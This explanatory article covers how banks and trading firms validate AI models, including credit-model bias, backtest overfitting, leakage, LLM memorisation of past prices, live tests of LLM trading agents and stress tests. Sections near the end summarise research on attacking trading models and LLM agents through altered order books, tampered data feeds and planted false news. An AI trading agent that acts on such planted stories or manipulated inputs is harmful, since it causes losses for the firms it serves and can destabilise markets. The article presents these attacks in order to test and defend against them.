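The researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, cut the bad rate among approved loans from 23.9% to 22.1%, but they still describe the potential of reject inference as modest. They gained more from correcting how models are tested. Their procedure randomly assigns each refused applicant an outcome based on an existing estimate of that person's PD, calculates the AUC over everyone, and averages the result over many repetitions. This reduced the typical error in AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. They estimate that a lender using the procedure to decide how many people to approve would earn about 8% more. The test covers one lender with unusually high default rates, so a mainstream bank might see a smaller benefit.

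A third remedy uses lenders with different cutoffs. If one lender refuses everyone with a PD above 10% and another accepts people up to 20%, the second lender's records show how some of the first one's rejects repay. This assumes that the rejects who went to the second lender resemble those who stopped looking for a loan, and that the second lender's prices and collection methods do not change who defaults. Both assumptions are doubtful. A higher interest rate, for example, can itself push a borrower into default. A bank can similarly compare strict and lenient loan officers, provided it assigns applications to them at random. Neither comparison shows how applicants refused by every lender or officer would repay.

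### How much does machine learning add?

Boosted trees are harder to check than a regression, so the bank needs to know how much better they predict. Baesens and colleagues compared the two on six large datasets. With a default rate of 15%, CatBoost, a boosted tree model, had an AUC of 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716, so CatBoost correctly ranked about five more of every hundred pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. They then removed defaulters until only one loan in 400 defaulted, and the advantage disappeared, with CatBoost at 0.683 and logistic regression at 0.689. In a separate experiment with samples of only 750 loans, the two were nearly level. These runs used the models' standard settings, and tuning might change the gaps. Even so, the trees probably need plenty of defaults to learn from. Our bank's large personal loan business may have enough defaults, but a portfolio of loans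 to big companies may not.

TabPFN-3 performs better when data are scarce. Its developers have already trained this tabular foundation model on a vast number of tables, many of them artificial. The bank supplies its past loans as examples, and the model estimates PDs for new loans without further training. When one loan in 400 defaulted, its AUC was 0.718. Across all 14 datasets its AUC averaged 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, but a statistical comparison gave a 43% chance that the two models are equal for practical purposes.

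Better data can improve a credit model as much as a better algorithm can. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.890 and XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, had 0.894. A logistic regression that used each borrower's daily behaviour had an AUC of 0.900, which was not significantly different from XGBoost's. With only month-end data, the same kind of regression had an AUC of 0.892. A bank that wants a model its validators can interpret might therefore do better to collect more detailed data than to switch to trees.

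*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, 2025) tested how well three large language models could predict loan repayment without being trained on the task. Their AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for a boosted-tree model. Averaging the tree model's predictions with those of the best language model lowered the AUC to 0.70. All three language models had fewer than ten billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's much larger ones.

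Language models look more useful for turning text into data. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) used them to convert text about borrowers into numbers and trained a separate neural network on the result. With the better language models, the text alone predicted default better than the structured data, which had an AUC of 0.616. Most models that combined the two did better still. That weak baseline left a lot of room for improvement, so a bank with full credit histories would probably gain less.

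### Equally accurate models, opposite decisions

When several models have almost the same AUC, a bank could reasonably choose any of them, but the choice may decide whether a particular applicant gets a loan. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that it arises because imperfect models can make mistakes on different applicants. Two models that each make 100 mistakes on the same 1,000 applicants may agree about everyone, if they make the same mistakes, or disagree about as many as 200 people, if they have no mistakes in common.

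Two credit models trained on the same data with the same method can be equally accurate, yet one may refuse an applicant the other would approve. Boosted trees often train on random samples of the loans, and neural networks start from random weights. A number called the seed determines these random draws, so a developer who changes only the seed may get a different decision for the same applicant.

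To measure this, the bank can train 20 models that differ only in their seeds, check that their accuracy is about the same, and count how many of the 190 pairs disagree about an applicant. If 14 models approve and 6 refuse, 84 pairs disagree, a conflict rate of 44%. For the whole portfolio, the bank can report ambiguity, the share of applicants for whom at least one of the other models would reverse the chosen model's decision. Ambiguity can only rise as the bank trains more models, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many were trained. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend measures of this kind for individuals and for whole datasets.

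In *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, Cavus (2026) tested how much a PD can change depending on which borrowers in the training data happen to default. The data included Taiwanese credit card customers and the HMEQ set of home equity loans. Cavus used a logistic regression to estimate each borrower's chance of default, drew 200 new sets of outcomes for the same borrowers from those chances, and trained a decision tree on each set. The average variance of the predicted PDs was about 0.0016 for the Taiwanese data and 0.012 for HMEQ, or typical swings of about 4 and 11 percentage points. Such swings could easily move an applicant across a cutoff of 11.8%.

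The bank's model would probably vary less, because single trees are much less stable than the long sequences of trees in boosted models. Cavus also varied the outcomes rather than the seed. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studied predictions of reoffending, found that multiplicity can be far milder than worst-case calculations suggest, since many different models may agree about most people. A bank would have to measure multiplicity on its own applicants.

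A bank can reduce this variation by averaging the PDs from many models. If a single model's estimate typically varies by 2 percentage points from seed to seed, the average of four varies by 1 point and the average of a hundred by 0.2, but the bank then has to run, validate and explain a hundred models. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the models share. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found in a healthcare case study that flaws in the data can make every equally good model treat some qualified people as risky. In lending, such flaws might lead every lender to refuse the same applicants, however many models each one averaged.

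The bank can also send a case to a loan officer when its models disagree. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tried a version of this with groups of fine-tuned language models, on tasks that included tables of data. Compared with checking a single model, using groups left far fewer wrong predictions unreviewed and sent moderately more cases to experts. But even a moderate number of reviews takes a lot of staff time. If a bank gets 10,000 applications a month and its models disagree on 12% of them, reviewing those cases at 20 minutes each takes 400 hours a month.

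Disagreement between models is also an imperfect guide to which cases need review, since their predictions can all agree and be wrong. When Cavus dropped the least stable predictions on a German credit dataset, recall rose from 92% to 100%, but on several other datasets it fell towards zero. Cavus interprets the fall as an accurate reflection of how little the trees had learned about the rarer outcome. Even so, a lender that automated the predictions that looked safest on those datasets would miss nearly all the cases it most wanted to catch.

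Models can also agree on every decision for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which two credit models made identical predictions, although gender influenced one of them and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. When models disagree but are equally accurate, as measured by AUC, the lender has to choose between them on some other basis. It could pick the one that refuses the fewest reliable women, or the one that approves the most people likely to pay late fees.

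## Testing a trading strategy on past data

The usual way to test a trading strategy is a backtest, which runs the strategy on past data as if it had been in use then. A bank can test a credit model on thousands of loans, most of which succeed or fail for their own reasons, but a trading firm has only one history of prices, and its staff already know roughly how that history went. A losing backtest is a good reason to drop a strategy, but a winning one is much weaker evidence that the strategy works, because a strategy that doesn't work can win a backtest in several ways.

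### The best of many trials

Traders usually summarise a backtest with the Sharpe ratio, the mean excess return divided by its standard deviation. The excess return is whatever the strategy earns above a safe asset such as government bills. With 252 trading days in a year,

annual Sharpe ratio = (mean daily excess return / standard deviation of daily excess returns) × √252

A strategy that returns an average of 0.05% a day more than Treasury bills, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 (0.05 × √252).

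The annualized Sharpe ratio measured on past data is only an estimate of the strategy's true ratio. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard error for a strategy with no skill as about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. With five years of data, the standard error is 0.447, so a single strategy with no skill has about one chance in 80 of showing a ratio above 1.

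Firms rarely test only one strategy, though. One popular rule holds a share whenever its average price over the last few days is above its average over a longer period, and testing every pair of periods up to 46 days takes 1,035 backtests. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 independent strategies on five years of data, and each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The standard error of each measured ratio is about 0.447. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the best strategy has an expected measured Sharpe ratio of 3.24 × 0.447, or about 1.45.

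Bailey and colleagues use an approximation for the expected maximum of N trials, in standard errors:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, γ is 0.5772 and e is 2.718. The approximation is slightly too high, giving 3.26 for 1,000 trials.

| Independent trials with no skill | Best Sharpe ratio expected in 1 year of data | In 5 years | Years of data that bring it down to 1 |
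|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

Holding back the last year of data for a final test helps less than it seems to. If the firm tries 20 worthless strategies on the held-back year and accepts any that pass at the 5% level, one will pass on average. The firm's researchers also lived through that year and may have designed the strategy with it in mind. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who avoided both problems by presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results over the next six months.

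### Correcting for the search

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction that compares a strategy with the luckiest of N worthless ones instead of with zero. The hurdle is

SR₀ = √V × E[max]

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is then

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) )

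SR and SR₀ are daily ratios, T is the number of daily returns, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Skew is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is above 3 when extreme days are more common than in a normal distribution. The DSR is the probability that a strategy with a true ratio of SR₀ would have done worse than this one did. People often misread it as the probability that the strategy has skill.

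Suppose the firm's best strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over five years, or 0.126 a day over 1,260 days. If the Sharpe ratios of its 1,000 trials vary as much as they would by chance alone, √V is 0.028 and the hurdle is 0.092 a day. With normal returns, the DSR is 0.89, below the usual 95% standard. A skew of −1 and a kurtosis of 10 would lower it only to 0.87. The number of trials matters much more. If the researcher discloses only 10 of the 1,000, the DSR rises to 0.998.

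The correction therefore depends on an honest record of the discarded results. *Machine Learning*, a paper on the website of the investment firm AQR, calls disclosing them the key to the problem. A manager selling a fund has little reason to keep that record, and an investor can't reconstruct it.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. The 1,035 moving-average rules are far from independent, so counting them all sets the hurdle too high. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) groups similar strategies into clusters and uses the number of clusters as N. *VST* (2026), which selected 20 portfolios from 852 correlated candidates, uses the full count and treats the resulting hurdle as an upper bound.

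Short tests make the hurdle very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) records 545 trials and a test that covered 139 days. Most of the trials did not produce a Sharpe ratio, so the paper calculates V from theory. The resulting hurdle for one strategy is a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 when annualized, which is far above what any of the paper's strategies achieved.

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) comes from Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*. It tests the way a firm picks its strategies by asking how often the winner in one part of the data does badly in the rest. The firm needs the daily returns of every strategy it tried and follows these steps:

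1. Cut the history into an even number of equal blocks, S.
2. Choose half of the blocks and find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in them.
3. Rank that strategy among all N in the other half, with 1 as the worst, and calculate ω = rank / (N + 1).
4. Repeat for every way of choosing half the blocks.

PBO = share of splits in which ln(ω / (1 − ω)) is zero or less

The logarithm is negative when the winner ranks in the bottom half. If it ranks 30th from the bottom of 99 strategies, ω is 0.30 and the logarithm is −0.85, so the split counts towards the PBO. If no strategy has any skill, the winner is as likely to rank below the median as above it, and the PBO is about 50%. Dividing the data into four blocks gives six splits, and dividing it into 16 gives 12,870.

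Unlike the DSR, the PBO does not need a formula for how returns are distributed, but it assumes that the blocks are comparable, which is doubtful if the market changed halfway through. It also measures only rank, so a firm whose strategies all lose money could have a PBO near zero if the same strategy loses least in every split.

### Leakage between training and testing

A strategy can also do well in a test because its model trained on information from the test period. Suppose a model predicts five-day returns and the test starts on day 101. The label for a training example from day 98 is the price change up to day 103, so the model trains on three days of test prices. Purging removes every training example whose label overlaps the test period. If there is also training data after the test period, firms often leave a gap before it, called an embargo, because inputs such as a 20-day average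 still include test prices.

The size of the gap varies between papers. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) removes five days on each side of the test block, while *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) uses 21 days each for the purge and the embargo. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) suggests a gap equal to the forecast horizon plus two or three half-lives, where a half-life is the time it takes for the data's dependence on their own past to fade by half. For five-day forecasts and a half-life of eight days, the gap would be 21 to 29 days.

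Purged splits let a firm test on its whole history, but they sometimes mean training a model on data from 2024 and testing it on 2021, when no trader would have had that data. *The Impossible Trinity* therefore recommends a walk-forward test to anyone who wants to quote expected live performance. The model is trained on all the data up to a date, tested on the period that follows, and then retrained with that period included.

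Wrong timestamps can also make a strategy look profitable, and purging doesn't fix them. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule on US shares that buys after a company beats forecasts or raises its outlook and bets against it after a miss or a cut. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade. When the rule could act only at the first market opening after each headline came out, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines released after the market closed, because matching by date let the rule trade on them at a closing price set before they came out.

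The choice of shares can also let future information into a test. Wang's test used 56 companies that are large in 2026, but an investor in January 2020 did not know which companies would still be large by then. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

### What past prices leave out

Even clean data on past prices comes from a market in which the strategy never traded, so a test on it can leave out the effects of trading, the simplest of which is cost. Wang had a language model rate the tone of each day's headlines, and shares with better ratings performed slightly better the next day. But the ranking changed so fast that a trader would have had to replace 82% of the top-rated group daily, and a cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have erased the gain.

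A backtest may also fill orders that would have gone unfilled in the real market. If a strategy offers to buy at £99.99 and the record shows a trade at that price, a simple backtest counts the order as filled, even though other orders may have been ahead of it in the queue. The order is most likely to fill when many people are selling, which is often just before the price drops further, so the missed trades tend to be the ones that would have made money. Chinese exchanges limit daily price moves, and *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) blocks its test agents from buying a share that has already risen to its limit.

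The strategy's own orders would also have moved the price. Wang adds a charge for this equal to the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of daily volume. For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume costs an extra 2% × √0.01, or 0.2%. A strategy with an expected gain of 0.1% a trade could therefore pass a backtest with small orders and lose money with large ones. A fixed formula can't show how other traders would react, which is one reason firms also test strategies in simulated markets.

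These choices are built into backtesting software, and *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) finds that different programs can give materially different Sharpe ratios for the same strategy. A strategy could pass the DSR and PBO tests in one program and look much worse in another.

### Language models that may recall the outcome

Purging the price data can't remove what a large language model (LLM) has learned from its training text. If that text runs up to 2025, it probably includes many articles about which shares fell in 2022 and why. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, and it got the direction right 75% of the time. For periods after its training cut-off, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is not clearly different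 from zero. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports a similar drop for Llama 3.3, whose measured recall fell to about zero in the year after its December 2023 cut-off.

Recall of this kind would inflate a backtest if the model used it to trade. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. The tests covered one half-year period in 2021 and another in 2024, in which the market rose by similar amounts (13.79% and 13.35%). The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the 2024 period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

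These declines are weaker evidence than they appear. A Sharpe ratio from half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five agents chose from the same shares in the same months, so their results are not independent. Li and colleagues also altered the inputs, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing the prices with a random walk, and 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. This is consistent with recall, but an agent that ignores most of its inputs would produce the same result.

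Masking, or hiding the companies' identities, allows a closer comparison because the agent trades the same days with and without real names. Zhu and colleagues gave agents only prices and trading volumes for large Chinese companies. When the share codes were visible, one model called a company a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more, although nothing in the data described the business. With the codes hidden, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. The researchers also tested whether the masking worked by asking ten models to identify the shares. The best model had the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the company and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time.

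Hiding the names changed the agents' reasoning far more than their profits. Zhu and colleagues tested the model Step-3.5-Flash this way over ten periods of about two months. When it could look up market data, its median return was −2.11% with real names and dates and −1.83% without them. Wang compared 43 pairs of runs, and those with real names returned 1.3 percentage points more on average. They also had more exposure to the market, which probably explains much of the difference. Showing GPT-5.6 Luna the names did not improve its forecasts.

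Models have clearly memorized information about past markets, but the evidence that they use it when trading is mixed. I put more weight on the masking experiments than on the before-and-after comparison because masking holds the market constant.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias* warns that masking may leave subtler cues. A more thorough but expensive remedy, used in *DatedGPT* (2026), is to train a separate model for each year only on text from that year or earlier.

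In tests that control for recall, LLM agents have shown little skill. Wang ran six small and mid-size models 91 times in the markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026 and calculated each run's alpha, the return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. In the 2026 period, the S&P 500 fund returned 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule returned 19.0%, while the models' average returns in masked runs ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%. Zhu and colleagues tested ten leading models over 548 trading days. One had a stock-picking alpha near zero, and the rest had negative alphas. A firm that looks only at returns could pay for stock-picking without noticing that it is getting market exposure instead.

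### Live tests

A live test avoids leakage and recall, because tomorrow's prices don't exist yet. Several research groups now run live contests for LLM agents. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) lasted 50 days, according to Wang, and the arena in *When Agents Trade* (2025) had run for two months when its developers described it. *AI-Trader* (2025), which covered US and Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, found that most agents had poor returns and weak risk management.

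Some individual results look much better. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes an agent that won a live contest to trade Tesla shares. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a paper account, which trades at real prices with pretend money. The largest record is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), in which an operator describes two fleets of its own agents.

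| Test | Period in 2026 | What ran | Result | Simple benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* | 11 May to 26 June | One agent trading Tesla | +13.51% | Holding Tesla: −14.7% |
| Jia and colleagues | 11 March to 28 August | One paper account | +34.5% | S&P 500 fund: +14.4% |
| *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, first fleet | 21 days in February and March | 3,505 accounts with real money, trading 12 cryptocurrencies | No sign of skill at predicting direction | None reported |
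| Second fleet | June to August | Agents created by users, mostly on paper | Lost money | Did worse than its retail benchmark |

The Tesla agent had a Sharpe ratio of 4.10, which would be extraordinary over several years. Over seven weeks, the standard error is about 2.8, so the 95% range is roughly −1.4 to 9.6, which is consistent with the agent having no skill. The agent was also the best of the contest's entrants, so even stronger evidence is needed to show skill, because the top result among several is more likely to be high by chance.

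In Jia and colleagues' test, the paper-trading account beat the market by 20 percentage points, though it also fell further from its peak along the way. This live record is not evidence about LLM trading, because the account ran on the system's fixed fallback rules. The researchers tested the versions with a working language model only by replaying past data.

Testing many agents doesn't make up for a short test period. All 3,505 accounts in the first fleet used the same language model and traded the same 12 coins over the same three weeks, so a bad week for those coins would have hurt most of the accounts at once. Running one agent several times at least shows how much of its result is luck. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

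It takes about (2 / Sharpe ratio)² years of returns to put a strategy's Sharpe ratio two standard errors above zero. A strategy with a true ratio of 1, which most investors would consider good, needs four years, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16. The vendor will probably have replaced the language model several times by then. A short record is equally weak evidence that a strategy lacks skill. Wang's runs each lasted about a year, and the standard error of a run's alpha was typically 7.2 percentage points, so even an agent that truly beat its benchmark by 10 points a year could easily have missed significance. Pooling the runs gives stronger evidence against skill, but only for large US shares, weekly decisions and models much less capable than the best now available.

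A few weeks of live trading can still show whether an agent sends valid orders, stays within its limits and pays the costs that the backtest assumed. A firm can learn more from a short record by scoring individual decisions instead of the total return. Wang compared each of the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and these agents ranked at the 54th. The shares they sold beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.32% over the next five trading days.

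## Stress tests and manipulated inputs

Testing a model on past loans and prices reveals only the failures that occur under past conditions. To find others, a firm has to test the model under hypothetical conditions. A recession or market panic can make a model fail, and a trader who profits from the model's mistakes may try to cause them.

### Testing the bank and testing the model

In the best-known kind of stress test, a supervisor describes a severe recession and a bank uses its models to estimate how much it would lose. Suppose a model predicts that the default rate on $2 billion of personal loans would rise from 3% to 8%. With a 60% loss on each default, expected losses rise from $36 million to $96 million, and the bank checks whether it has enough capital to absorb them. The result depends on the 8% prediction being accurate. If 12% of borrowers would actually default, the losses would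 be $144 million, and the bank could pass a test it should have failed.

A stress test of the model itself checks whether the 8% is believable. Legal 500 reports that Jessica Rusu of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in October 2026 that firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. She treated this as part of operational resilience, though, which concerns outages at least as much as wrong predictions.

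### One credit model in a recession

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose our bank's old logistic regression has a single input, D, the percentage of income that a borrower spends on debt payments:

PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −5 + 0.06 × D

The new boosted trees give the same PDs for any D up to 45%. Almost nobody in the training data had a D above 45%, so the trees have no splits above that point and give everyone there a PD of 9.1%.

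The bank has equal numbers of borrowers at four levels of D. The validator chooses a scenario in which 40% of borrowers lose half their income, which doubles their D, and the rest lose nothing. The validator then recomputes the PDs for those who lose income.

| D now | PD now, both models | D after losing half of income | Regression's new PD | Trees' new PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 40% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
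| 30% | 3.9% | 60% | 19.8% | 9.1% |
| 40% | 6.9% | 80% | 45.0% | 9.1% |
| 45% | 9.1% | 90% | 59.9% | 9.1% |
| Average | 5.5% | | 32.9% | 8.6% |

The two models would have looked identical in a normal year, but in this test the regression predicts a default rate of 16.5% over the whole portfolio and the trees predict 6.7%. These figures include the 60% of borrowers whose income stays the same. Before the test, the bank required the prediction to be within two percentage points of 15%, the default rate among similar borrowers in a comparable past recession. The regression passes, but the trees' prediction is more than eight points too low, which would mean about $100 million of unexpected losses.

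This doesn't make the regression trustworthy. Its training data included no borrowers with a D of 90% either, so its PD of 59.9% is an extrapolation that happens to rise in the right direction.

The result also depends on how the validator shifts the inputs. The simplest method is to spread the same loss of income evenly, so that everyone loses 20%. The regression then predicts a default rate of only 9.3%, because the PD curve gets steeper as D rises and an even shock pushes few people onto the steep part. In a real recession, some people lose all their wages while others lose none. Inputs also tend to move together. Someone who loses a job may soon run up a credit card balance and miss a payment, so a test that changes only income creates combinations of inputs that few real borrowers have.

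A reverse stress test starts from the failure and works back to its cause. At 8% interest, the portfolio stops making money when the average probability of default (PD) reaches 11.8%. According to the regression, that happens when about 23% of borrowers lose half their income. Managers can then discuss whether 23% is plausible, which is easier than agreeing on the worst recession they can imagine. The same search on the trees finds no such point, because their average PD is only 8.6% even if every borrower loses half their income. A validator should treat that as a fault in the model rather than a sign of strength.

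When a model has dozens of inputs, a computer has to search many combinations of changes for the smallest one that makes the model fail. Someone has to define "smallest", because a 10% fall in income is common while a 10% fall in age is impossible. Validators can rank changes by how often borrowers have experienced similar ones, but the test then relies partly on past data, which it was supposed to avoid.

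### When Covid-19 broke the link

Stress tests that change only a model's inputs assume that the relationship between those inputs and defaults stays the same. In 2020 that relationship changed. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to 14.8% in April, and a model fitted to earlier recessions would have predicted a sharp rise in defaults. But the share of credit card lending at least 30 days overdue fell from about 2.7% at the start of 2020 to about 1.6% in mid-2021, according to Federal Reserve data. Congress had added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July 2020 and sent most adults up to $1,200, so some people who lost their jobs had more money than before.

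Payment relief made credit records a less reliable guide to who would default. Many borrowers could pause their payments, and if they were up to date when the pause began, US law required lenders to keep reporting them as up to date. Someone who had run out of money could therefore have the same recent credit record as someone who paid every month. A model that relied on unemployment would have overestimated defaults, while one that relied on payment records could have underestimated them among people whose relief was about to end. In a model that used both, these errors might have offset each other by chance.

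The episode also left lenders with misleading training data, because losing a job appears to have little effect on default in loans from 2020 and 2021. A validator can simulate this kind of break by keeping the inputs and changing the outcomes. For example, the validator might assume that borrowers with paused payments default at three times the predicted rate once support ends, then check which approvals the bank would regret. The validator has to choose that multiplier by judgement, because the data available in 2019 could not have supplied it.

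### Simulated markets

A lender's own decisions rarely cause a recession, but a trading strategy's orders can contribute to a crash. Firms and central banks study this effect by building simulated markets. Each has an order book that matches orders by an exchange's rules, and agents that trade in it, such as market makers, trend followers and investors who buy assets that look underpriced. The tester runs the market with and without the strategy, then adds shocks such as a huge sell order or a market maker that stops quoting.

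The usual check for realism compares the statistical features of simulated prices with those of real ones. Extreme days should be more common than in a normal distribution, turbulent days should come in clusters, and one day's return should do little to predict the next. Very different simulators can pass this check. It matters more whether the other agents respond to the strategy's orders as real traders would, but firms have much less data on that.

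A single setting can determine the result of a stress test. Suppose ten funds each sell once the price has fallen by a set amount, at 4%, 6% and so on up to 22%, and a shock lowers the price by 4%. If each sale lowers the price by another percentage point, the first fund sells, the fall reaches 5% and the selling stops. If each sale lowers it by two points, each sale triggers the next until all ten funds have sold and the price has fallen 24%.

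An orderly simulation is also weak evidence that its agents are sensible. Aldridge recounts a 1993 experiment in which simulated traders bid at random but could not make loss-making trades. Their market allocated goods almost as efficiently as one with human traders. It lost this efficiency when the constraint was removed, so the efficiency came mostly from the rules rather than the traders' decisions.

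The type of agent also affects the results. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Some used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates the reward of each action from experience. These investors all withdrew, even when the fund's assets were strong. LLM-based investors never withdrew when the assets were strong, but their decisions were hard to predict when the assets were middling.

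Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learning result to the "hot stove effect". An agent that takes an early loss after staying in the fund stops choosing to stay, so it never gets the experience that would correct its estimate. A firm that used Q-learning agents in its simulator would prepare for runs on healthy funds, while one that used LLM agents might conclude that such runs don't happen.

An agent's reward can matter as much as its architecture. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained RL agents with different rewards and found that herd-followers caused the most frequent but shortest episodes of stress, while manipulators caused the fewest but longest. These patterns help in recognising each kind of agent, but they can't show how many of each a real market contains.

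### Small changes to market data

Validators often test a trading model by adding random noise to its inputs, but this understates how far an opponent could move its output. Suppose a forecast adds up 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and every input shifts up or down by 0.1. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel and the forecast typically moves by 0.01. If they all push the forecast the same way, it moves by 0.1, ten times as far.

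Goldblum and colleagues applied this idea to order books in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020). They compared how sensitive different neural networks were and showed that small, well-chosen changes could lead a model to a wrong forecast. Order books are harder to alter than images, the usual subject of such research, because orders come in whole numbers of shares and may remain in the book and affect later data. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) considered an attacker who can alter the data feed itself. Small changes misled three prediction models, including in tests where the attacker did not know how the model worked, and the defences the researchers tried had limits.

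These threats need different defences. A firm can secure its data feed, but it can't stop other people from placing orders. Against manipulative orders, it depends on a less sensitive model and on the exchange's rules against manipulation. Neither experiment shows that an attacker would have made money in a live market, where a wrong forecast may not lead to a trade and other traders may take the other side.

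### False news and reworded prompts

Newer work focuses on LLM agents, which can be misled by an ordinary sentence. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) altered one component of a trading agent at a time, such as its market information or its record of holdings. Small changes spread through later decisions, leading to large losses and extreme concentration in a few positions. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) notes that these tests assume access to the agent's internal systems. They are therefore better evidence about software faults and break-ins than about what an outsider could do by publishing a false story.

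*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tests manipulation by an outsider. One false claim succeeded in every trial when it named a source and in none when the researchers removed the source. Earlier work found that the claimed publisher made no difference to models that only forecast. If both results hold, a firm can't test the forecasting part of an agent and assume that the rest will react the same way.

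Success rates like these need controls, because an LLM agent may change its decision even when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose an agent decides to buy 100 times. Running it again on identical inputs changes 8 decisions, adding an irrelevant paragraph changes 20, and adding a false story changes 55. Only the 35 extra changes between the last two tests are clearly due to what the story claims. *Fake News, Real Crashes* controls for the randomness of repeated runs but acknowledges that it does not control for the effect of adding a block of text. The result about the source is more convincing than the general success rates, because removing a few words leaves the block almost unchanged.

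Many systems divide the work among several agents. In a common design described in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), analyst agents read news, accounts and social media, and a coordinator combines their views into a trading decision. According to the summary in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the way the agents are connected and the coordinator's instructions can weaken the effect of hostile posts, but *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* found no design that was inherently robust.

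*AutoRedTrader* (2026) cites evidence that LLM trading agents are highly sensitive to small changes of wording, so an agent may change its decision even when its inputs contain nothing false. In their tests of recall, however, Li and colleagues found that large changes to the inputs left most predictions the same. An agent could have both faults, so a firm should test for both. Rewording a report without changing its meaning should not affect the decision, while changing a reported profit to a loss usually should.

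### Many models failing together

Each firm validates its models separately, so ten lenders that buy the same credit model can all validate it properly and still underestimate the risk of lending to the same borrowers in the same month. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the lenders used ten independent models, the chance that five or more would fail in the same year would be about 1 in 16,000, whereas a single shared model has a 1 in 20 chance of failing for all ten lenders at once.

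Firms' models can share training data, a vendor, a cloud provider or a base model (the general-purpose LLM on which firms build their own agents). The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of heavy reliance on a small cluster of providers. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank made the same point, citing recent outages at Microsoft and Google's cloud services. Outages are easy to notice, but each firm may mistake a shared model error for its own bad luck.

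Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a market in which agents traded books for the company's staff, gives some reason to doubt that firms' own instructions will make their agents different from one another. When the researchers reran the market with other models and other instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But they measured how well the agents bargained, not how alike they were, and trading books is very different from trading bonds.

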